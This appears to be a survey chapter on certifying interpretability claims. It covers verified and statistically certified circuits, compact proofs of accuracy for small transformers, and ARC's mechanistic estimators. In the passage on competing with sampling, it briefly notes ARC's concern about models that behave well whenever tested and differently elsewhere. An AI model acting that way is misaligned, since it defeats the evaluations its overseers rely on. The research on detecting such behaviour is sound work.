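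In exchange, the engineers have to defend an assumption about the probe or the generator. There is no formula over pixels for "a pedestrian is in view", but they can write "this probe misses at most 1.5 percent of pedestrians on these roads" into a contract and measure whether it holds.

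## How can a claim about a circuit be certified?

Researchers usually support a claim about a circuit with a faithfulness score, which they measure on sample inputs under one rule for replacing the activations outside the circuit. The score describes only those inputs and that rule, though readers tend to take it as a general fact about the network. To put the circuit into a specification, an engineer needs a declared domain and a certificate. For small networks, a verifier can prove that the circuit agrees with the network over a whole region of inputs. For larger ones, a statistical test can show, with a stated error rate, how often the circuit passes an intervention.

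### What a score can hide

The replacement rule can determine the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on reworded questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

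Yavuz then gave the same neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. Their activations are nearly constant across questions. Zeroing them removes a steady signal that the model needs, but there is no evidence that the signal contains anything about Paris. Someone who tried only zero ablation could easily have called these neurons capital neurons.

Whether a circuit counts as faithful can also depend on the inputs used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of several variants of the same task, then tested the circuits on each other's inputs. Both circuits stayed faithful in only 43 of 136 pairs. The choice of comparison task can also change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components passed the standard necessity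 test because damaging them harmed performance on the task, but it harmed performance on other tasks just as much.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample of inputs with a continuous region. Let f_G be the full network, and let f_C be the same network with everything outside circuit C fixed at values α. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

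‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is a tolerance. In practice Z is a set of small neighborhoods around chosen inputs.

One circuit for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) keeps the first unit and sets the second to zero. The second unit already outputs zero for any x between 0 and 1, so testing the circuit at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would show a perfect match. But at x = 1.2, the network outputs 1.4 and the circuit outputs 1.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit is input-robust over the range 0 to 1.1 but not over 0 to 1.2.

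This definition still depends on the choice to set the other parts to zero. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a patching-robust circuit, which must match the network on a list of reference inputs when the other parts are given the values they take on any input in Z. In the example, the second unit takes values from 0 to 0.2 as the input runs from 0 to 1.2. At the reference input 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, but the circuit could output anything up to 0.7, so it fails.

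Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into a single network. They place the two side by side, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs, and the full network's activations fill in the parts that the circuit lacks. The claim about the circuit is then an ordinary query, which they run with α,β-CROWN.

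Their algorithm finds a circuit by starting from the whole network and trying to remove one part at a time, keeping each removal that passes a test. They compared a test on sampled inputs with a test that requires a proof, and found 100 circuits with each test on four image datasets. The parts are single neurons for the digit images and convolutional filters for the rest.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time: sampled | Time: proved | Parts: sampled | Parts: proved |
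|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, because the algorithm never removes a part without a proof. The more useful result is that robustness on TaxiNet requires about one extra filter and three minutes of computing. The results for patching robustness are similar. On the same dataset, 57 percent of circuits chosen with zero patching and 63 percent of those chosen with average values were patching-robust. The proved circuits were no larger and took about three minutes each to compute.

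The low percentages for sampled circuits are a serious problem for published circuits, most of which rely on samples. But the results come from small vision networks, and each proof covers only images very close to the ones in a batch. The proof also shows only that the circuit agrees with the network, so if the network steers the wrong way on a runway image covered by the proof, a faithful circuit does too.

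### What "minimal" means

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to read, and often describe the result as minimal. Hadad and colleagues show how much that word can vary, using a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with XOR. Equal parts cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here only if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

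| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Removing any single part of the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes it unfaithful, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. An algorithm that removes one part at a time can therefore stop at three parts when one would be enough.

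A search for a minimal circuit can get stuck because adding a part can break a working circuit. In one example, the circuit {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the test requires robustness to both input changes and patching, and the patching region includes the input region. In that case, a single pass through the parts ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The proof also assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs is reachable. This is a strong assumption, since the activations of units in a trained network are often correlated.

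Under the same conditions, they can sometimes prove that no smaller circuit exists. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts such that every faithful circuit includes at least one part from each group. For example, if {a, b} and {c, d} are both blocking sets, every faithful circuit has at least two parts. Checking every group would take too long, so they checked groups of up to three parts, which gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly that size.

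### Stability when the examples change

Replacing a few example images with equivalent ones can noticeably change the circuit that a discovery algorithm finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies the discovery step. By default for images, the method deletes each example with probability 0.6, runs an existing discovery algorithm on the remainder, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a part in the circuit if the results show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the algorithm would select that part more than 95 percent of the time. It certifies a part as outside the circuit if the algorithm would leave it out more than 95 percent of the time. If neither condition is met, the method abstains and leaves the part out.

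The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose somebody changes one image. This can affect a run only if the run keeps that image, which happens 40 percent of the time, so a part with 95 percent support still has at least 55 percent. After r changes, support falls by at most 1 − 0.6ʳ. Two changes could cost 64 points and leave the part without a majority. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the guarantee covers

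r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes, which is 1 for these settings. Deleting 99 percent of the examples would raise it to 59, the largest value that Anani and colleagues report, but then the dataset must be large enough for the discovery algorithm to work with the remaining 1 percent.

Their theorem is that every certified part keeps its status after the changes. The formula seems to guarantee only that the part keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker. If support fell from 95 to 55 percent, the part would still have a majority, but a new run with the same threshold would abstain on it.

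Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 kinds of object in the image classifier ResNet-101. The certified circuits labeled 95 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 83 percent for uncertified ones, and used about half as many parts. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits labeled 94 percent correctly, the uncertified ones 60 percent, and the full network 7 percent. The researchers take these results as evidence that certification removes spurious parts and keeps the concept.

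The last comparison matters for contracts because a circuit that is right 94 percent of the time on photographs where the network is right 7 percent of the time doesn't describe what the network does on those photographs. The test for each class also uses only images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent on crocodiles. The certificate covers which parts the search selects, but not whether the circuit agrees with the network on any input.

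This method has the advantage of needing no verifier. It can wrap any discovery algorithm, takes about 2.4 times as long as running that algorithm once, and also worked on the language model GPT-2 small.

### What a statistical certificate costs

No current verifier can handle a language model with billions of parameters, so claims about its circuits have to be supported by experiments. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many experiments a claim needs.

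In one of their tasks, the model has to complete a sentence with a name. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the answer is Mary. In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is John. The experimenter runs the first prompt but replaces the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with their outputs from the second prompt. The trial succeeds if the model now prefers John. A typical claim is that there is a set of at most three heads for which more than 90 percent of trials succeed.

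Suppose the true rate for one set of heads is 0.95. The experimenter can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. If the true rate were only 0.9, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and at lower rates it would be less. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every trial and assert the claim once the score reaches 20, with an error rate α of at most 0.05.

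When the true rate is 0.95, the logarithm of the score grows per trial by an average of

0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.0167.

The target is ln 20, or about 3, so it takes about 180 trials. He and colleagues prove that no valid test that is sure to reach the right conclusion can need fewer on average. Their general bound is

log(1/α) / D*,

where D* is the information distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence the best available experiment provides per trial. In this example the nearest such mechanism has a success rate of exactly 0.9, and D* is 0.0167.

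| True success rate | Minimum average trials for "above 0.9" at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 180 |
| 0.91 | about 5,200 |
| 0.905 | about 21,000 |

When the true rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the amount of testing required. In practice, experimenters need more testing than the lower bound because they don't know the true rate in advance and usually have many sets of heads to consider. In a small recurrent network and six GPT-2 models, He and colleagues needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

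If D* is zero, more data can't help. He and colleagues construct a recurrent network and a one-way chain that give identical outputs at a chosen delay. Someone who sees only the input and that output can't tell which one is running. With a single noisy recording from inside the system, they can tell with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals, at least when the requirement concerns how the model works.

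The usual practice is to score every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and see whether any beats the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, one may pass by luck. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38 percent of the time on batches of 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time on batches of 2,000. The certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 test audits of the GPT-2 models.

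### Certificates for larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the first live trial, they recorded each claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range in 89 percent of cases. Every certified set also passed its threshold on fresh prompts. The team also certified a claim about the mechanism by which five of the models refuse harmful requests.

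The 220 successes are weak evidence of how often circuit claims are true in general, because the team registered claims that the pilot already supported. The accurate predictions of the resources required are more impressive, since they let an engineer decide beforehand whether a claim is practical to certify.

A single successful set of three heads shows that three are enough. To show that no pair is enough, the team had to rule out every pair. These models have between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, and ruling them out took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the team certified both that a set was enough and that no smaller set was. This established the exact size of the smallest circuit, as measured by this intervention and a threshold of 0.9.

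Those sizes differ between models that perform equally well. Three Qwen2.5 models recall capitals with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models need exactly three. The original GPT-2 needs three heads for the Mary-and-John task. Five other GPT-2 models, which differ from one another only in random seed, need two each, and no two use the same pair. A circuit claim therefore applies to only one set of weights, and a team that retrains the model has to certify the claim again.

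Circuit size can also change without much change in the mechanism. Over the second half of one GPT-2 model's training, the success rate of its best pair of heads moved between 93.7 and 96.3 percent, while the model's accuracy stayed near 99 percent. With a threshold of 95 percent, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back. A contract that stated the success rate would be more informative.

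All these certificates describe an average over a particular source of prompts. For the Mary-and-John task, that source is 12 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A rate of 95 percent allows 1 failure in 20, and the certificate doesn't identify which prompts fail. It also doesn't correct a badly chosen intervention. A large enough sample would certify that zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons lowers the margin, even though those neurons contain no apparent information about Paris.

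### Several circuits can fit equally well

In the XOR example, {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} are all exactly faithful, and no two of them share a part. Faithful circuits are not unique in trained networks either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduce XOR perfectly. On average, each had 536 interpretations, meaning assignments of logic gates to units that fit the activations.

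The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to use their capacity efficiently. But Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale has to show why.

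Results from GPT-2 give little support to that expectation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each picks the right name every time when everything else is set to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a working circuit with three edges, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realizations.

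That conclusion may overrate the circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about what guessing between two names would give, even though more than nine-tenths of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges are important or the additional edges interfere, as v₂ does when added to v₁. An optimizer that can switch some 32,500 edges on or off might also assemble a circuit that the intact network hardly uses. A circuit's perfect performance in isolation is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally works.

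There is also evidence that the problem is less severe than it appears from these counts. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits, so some of the variety may be in the descriptions and not in the mechanism. In a second experiment, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simple question about *The Lion King* into a two-step one, which changed the answer from Scar to Simba. In 28 such successful cases across three models, Yavuz looked for two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons that could each tip the model toward the new answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having drawn the line between low and high confidence after looking at some of the results.

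Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation is useful for prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is good enough for some contracts. If a verifier has proved that a circuit stays within δ of the network over a region, a bound on the circuit's output there gives a bound on the network's, whether or not other circuits would also have worked. The reply fails when a contract depends on the circuit being the only route to a behavior.

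### Backup paths

Deleting or monitoring a circuit for an unwanted behavior can fail if the network has another way to produce the same behavior. Chen and colleagues recount two examples. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally supply the name, and then largely restore the answer. McGrath and colleagues called similar compensation by other components the hydra effect. Other paths may be active all along. Makou and colleagues cite work finding that several parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time.

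An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the deleted part was idle, and a certificate that a circuit is sufficient doesn't prove that deleting it will stop the behavior. Even patching robustness doesn't prove this, because the values it allows for the rest of the network come from ordinary runs, in which a backup that becomes active only after damage is inactive. Engineers who delete a circuit should test or verify the edited network directly.

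Patching can also cause the opposite mistake. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once each side states its goal. A contract about normal operation needs the stricter goal of identifying the mechanism the model normally uses, because a pathway that is dormant during normal driving can't explain why the car brakes.

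### Testing the explanation as well as the circuit

People who agree on a circuit can still disagree about the algorithm it runs. One way to compute XOR is to work out "a or b" and "a and b", then check that only the first is true. Another is to check for "a without b" or "b without a". To test such an algorithm, researchers map its intermediate steps to groups of units, swap activations between inputs, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their small XOR network, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings. Because two incompatible algorithms can pass this test, passing it doesn't establish which one the network uses.

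Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose stricter tests, which borrow from a method for analyzing ordinary programs. The researcher must supply a function that translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and another that translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

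| | For each step alone | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The internal states match | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| Substituting the explanation leaves the network's output unchanged | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

Checking each step of an explanation separately isn't enough. If an explanation has 20 steps and each is wrong on a different 5 percent of inputs, every step passes at ε = 0.05, yet the whole chain might never be right. Palumbo and colleagues argue that earlier approaches tend to compare outputs without directly checking the internal states.

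Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a 2-SAT formula, a logic formula with two variables per clause, has a solution. Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments to try. According to their explanation, the first block reads the formula into a list of clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block evaluate the formula under various assignments. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The explanation of the first block matched the model's internal states on every test formula, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on ε of 0.0000374.

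For the 34 neurons they compared two accounts. In the simple one, a neuron turns on if the formula is true under any assignment on its list. The other uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also turn a neuron off. The upper bounds on the error rates were:

| | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the neurons' states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's answer when substituted | 0.29% | 1.28% |

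The simple account is better when judged by outputs alone, but it misdescribes the neurons on nearly a third of formulas. An engineer who wanted an invariant about those neurons would need the figures in the first row, and neither figure is low enough to rely on.

The axioms also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied them to Nanda and colleagues' account of a network that does modular addition, where the intermediate values are continuous. When they rounded the values of one step to a single decimal place, the error bound was 100 percent. When they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation, there were no mismatches. The looser definition ignores harmless variation but, as they acknowledge, also weakens the check on the network's internal behavior. A specification that relies on such an error rate has to define a match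 as precisely as it defines the inputs.

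## Does understanding a mechanism make a proof shorter?

If a network has a limited number of possible inputs, its accuracy can be proved without understanding how it works, by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. But the work grows exponentially with the length of the input, so this is practical only for toy problems. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that knowing how a network works can shorten the proof, but the shortest proofs in the paper guarantee much lower accuracy than the networks actually have.

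### A network that picks the largest number

The task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on it, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, from different random starts. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92 percent of all possible inputs.

The head gives each number in the sequence a score, which depends almost entirely on the number itself and rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

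The hardest inputs are close calls, such as 50, 49, 49, 49. Here the head puts about 53 percent of its attention on the 50 and 47 percent on the three 49s together. If it attended only to one number, that number's output score would be about 21.7 points above the average alternative. The score for 50 therefore exceeds the score for 49 by roughly (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or 1.5 points.

Each proof consists of a program and a written argument. The program uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its true accuracy, and the argument shows that the bound holds whatever the weights are. Most of the proof's length is the record of the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 versions of the program and ran them on all 151 networks.

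### Fewer cases to check

The brute-force program runs all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, sequences. It finds the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The first saving comes from the form of the attention calculation. Take the sequence 5, 40, 60, 20, where the right answer is 60, and compare 60 with some wrong answer. The network is right if the wrong answer's score minus the score of 60 is negative. Softmax divides everything by the same positive total, and multiplying by that total doesn't change the sign. What remains is a sum with a separate term for each number in the sequence. Let c be the combined contribution of 60 and 20, and let g(5) and g(40) be the contributions of the other two. Now suppose the network is right on two simpler sequences, 5, 5, 60, 20 and 40, 40, 60, 20. Then

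c + 2g(5) < 0  and  c + 2g(40) < 0.

Averaging the two gives c + g(5) + g(40) < 0, so the network is right on the original sequence too. (This leaves out position, which the actual proof handles by assuming the least favorable order.)

The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose them. The program also calculates the network's internal tables once and reuses them. These changes cut the work to 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and the program still proves an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The advantage grows with the length of the input. If the network had to find the largest of ten numbers, brute force would have to check about 10¹⁸ sequences, but there would still be at most 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers.

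To save more, the program has to work with pairs of numbers instead of triples, since there are at most 4,096 pairs. This requires knowing more about the mechanism. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible value of the last number in the sequence and a column for each possible value of the number it attends to. If the last number didn't affect the scores, all the rows would be identical and one list of 64 scores could replace the table. The real table is close to this. It is nearly rank one, which means that a single pattern, scaled differently in each row, accounts for almost all of it. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

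The program can also group small numbers together and assume the worst case for the whole group, because a number five below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Researchers usually ablate parts of a network by replacing their values with zeros or averages, but a proof can't rely on those substitutes. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal, or worst-case, ablation, in which each unexplained part takes whatever value hurts the network's performance most.

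The direct path's entries are around 2.5 points in size. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, a program that looks up the actual entries for a final 49 may show that they are harmless. A program that saves time by using the worst entries for any final number has to allow for an extra 2.5 points in favor of 49. This is more than the lead of 1.5, so the program can't certify the sequence even if the network gets it right.

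Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss with the "mean+diff trick." Suppose the network's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the program must find its lowest value without checking every combination of x, y and z.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f, for the two values of x | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |
| g, for the two values of z | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 |

The true minimum is 9, whichever value y takes. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which suggests that the network could be wrong. But this takes f at y = 0 and g at y = 1, which can't happen together. We can avoid this by moving the average of g for each y, which is 10 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, into f. The new f is at least 10 for either y, and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9. The program still handles only two variables at a time.

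The average results over the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with mean+diff | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Pairs, with naively simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last row amounts to about 57 sequences out of nearly 17 million. The program in that row replaces the table for the direct path with a simpler one and uses a crude bound on the difference. With a better bound on that difference, it proves 63.3 percent.

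The results support a link between understanding and length. Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to determine a network's behavior after accepting a proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, because each of the 64⁴ inputs has 64 output scores. The first shortcut leaves 2¹⁴, and the proofs based on pairs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Accuracy of understanding also matters. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention tables were closer to rank one. The team couldn't shorten the check on the copying step, apparently because they didn't know how the network stores the table for that step so compactly.

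Unlike local robustness proofs, these guarantees cover every possible input. They are averages, but the program calculates them by certifying groups of sequences, so it could in principle list the certified sequences. An engineer could use that list as a precondition under which the network is always right. This works because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, unlike "a pedestrian is in view".

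### Small errors that might add up

The attention table is the product of several matrices, each of which is also close to a simple one. Simplifying the finished table leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, but the error bound must then cover the worst way the separate errors could combine. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and consider it the main obstacle to compact proofs.

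Suppose 1,024 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10.24 in size. If their signs are unrelated, the typical size is 0.01 × √1,024, or 0.32. A lead of 1.5 points is well above 0.32, but a total of 10.24 could reverse it. To rule that out, the prover has to either show why the terms largely cancel or calculate them all.

Depth should make this worse. In the example, the worst case is 32 times the typical error. If a second layer has the same ratio and passes on the first layer's error at full strength, the two factors multiply to about 1,000. Ten such layers would give about 10¹⁵. The relaxations used by general verifiers also loosen with depth. Splitting the inputs into more cases can tighten them, but it makes the proof longer.

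More research on the mechanism might not help. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers. It may not build up simply because nothing causes it to, and the absence of a cause is hard to turn into a proof.

### Shuffles and sums

Two other studies from 2024 applied the method to networks with a ReLU layer. In one, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the main task concerns the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network takes one of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

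The verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. The idealized network has a symmetry that makes the right answer's lead the same for every pair, so one calculation covers them all. The program then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized network's. Wherever the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must give the right answer.

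The program certified at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as brute force, which is a modest saving. The method also helped settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had explained the same kind of network differently. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either explanation. Patching had been less decisive on the small XOR network, where two incompatible algorithms both passed.

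The verifier is also sound whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation produces an idealized network far from the real one, which makes the bound looser but still valid. Engineers could therefore use an explanation from a source they don't trust.

The second study, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, concerns networks that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier work had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had treated the layer itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates the integral

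∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. Here c is a candidate answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each unit in the layer supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas.

With this explanation, the program can bound the error without running the network on every pair of numbers. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the program can bound each rectangle's error from its width and position. In the main network, the bounds for the four frequencies are between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the real errors are 3 to 5 percent. Most of the gap arises because some rectangles overlap and others leave spaces, and those errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues knew this but had no quick way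 to calculate how much they cancel. Their result bounds the error of only one layer, so it doesn't guarantee the network's answers.

### Larger models and automated proofs

The method is not widely used. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for grading any explanation of a mechanism, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, but cites only three studies of it. No published compact proof seems to cover a language model trained on ordinary text. Such a proof would have to handle many layers, MLPs and normalization, while Gross and colleagues' networks had one layer and no MLPs or normalization. It would also need a formal definition of a correct output.

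AI systems may change how much of this work people have to do. They can already prove difficult theorems. For example, an internal Claude model produced Anthropic's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has a computer-checked version. Compact proofs suit AI systems well because a sound verifier can test thousands of proposed explanations and keep the one with the best bound, without anyone having to trust the system that wrote them. But nobody seems to have published a compact proof found this way. An AI system would also face the same obstacle as a person if there is no short reason why a network's errors stay small.

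### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that funded their study, works mainly on this approach. It presumes that quantities are independent unless someone has found a reason they aren't. In the example with 1,024 terms, ARC would expect a total of around 0.32 rather than allow for the worst case of 10.24.

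When x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the earlier units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) each average about 0.399. Given only these averages, an estimator that presumes independence would put the average of the product h₁h₂ at 0.399², or about 0.159. The true average is 0, because the two units are never active together. Accounting for this relationship adds a covariance of about −0.159, which makes the estimate exact. In this approach, understanding a mechanism improves an estimate instead of shortening a proof.

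The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimates mechanistic, without formally defining the term. The main rule is that an estimator may not assume that a function behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a function of n bits for which a rough argument suggests an average output of 0. If someone then tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n, because it counts only the inputs it has checked. Even if the function always returns 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can estimate an average of 1. ARC is concerned about models that behave well whenever they are tested and differently elsewhere, which is why it uses a rule that looks perverse for an ordinary function.

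### What an estimate gives up

An estimate can be wrong, and ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that a mechanistic estimator could perform terribly if its assumptions are false. It argues that whenever an estimator fails, some structure explains the failure, and a better estimator could use that structure. ARC calls this conjecture the no-coincidence principle. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks for studying a formal version of it. Even if the principle is true, an engineer can't use it to tell whether a particular estimate has missed something.

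ARC has also tried to state formally what makes an estimator accurate. Its *Research update* on heuristic estimators reports barriers on two test problems, even with only a few simple arguments to consider.

Wu and colleagues' verifier remains sound even if the explanation is false, but ARC's estimators may use an explanation without checking it. *Competing with sampling* defends this choice. It proposes building the explanation alongside the network during training, with a guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, so a safety reviewer couldn't check it by reading it either.

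A mechanistic estimate therefore doesn't certify that a component meets a contract clause containing "always" or "at least 95 percent". It could still be evidence, particularly about failures too rare to show up in tests.

### Results on random networks

ARC's main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The problem is to estimate the average output of an untrained network with random weights when its inputs are normally distributed. ARC's method does this without running the network, whereas sampling runs it on many inputs and averages the results.

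The method tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. At each layer, the method calculates the new cumulants from the weights and the previous layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, on the assumption that higher orders don't matter. In a wide random network, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer.

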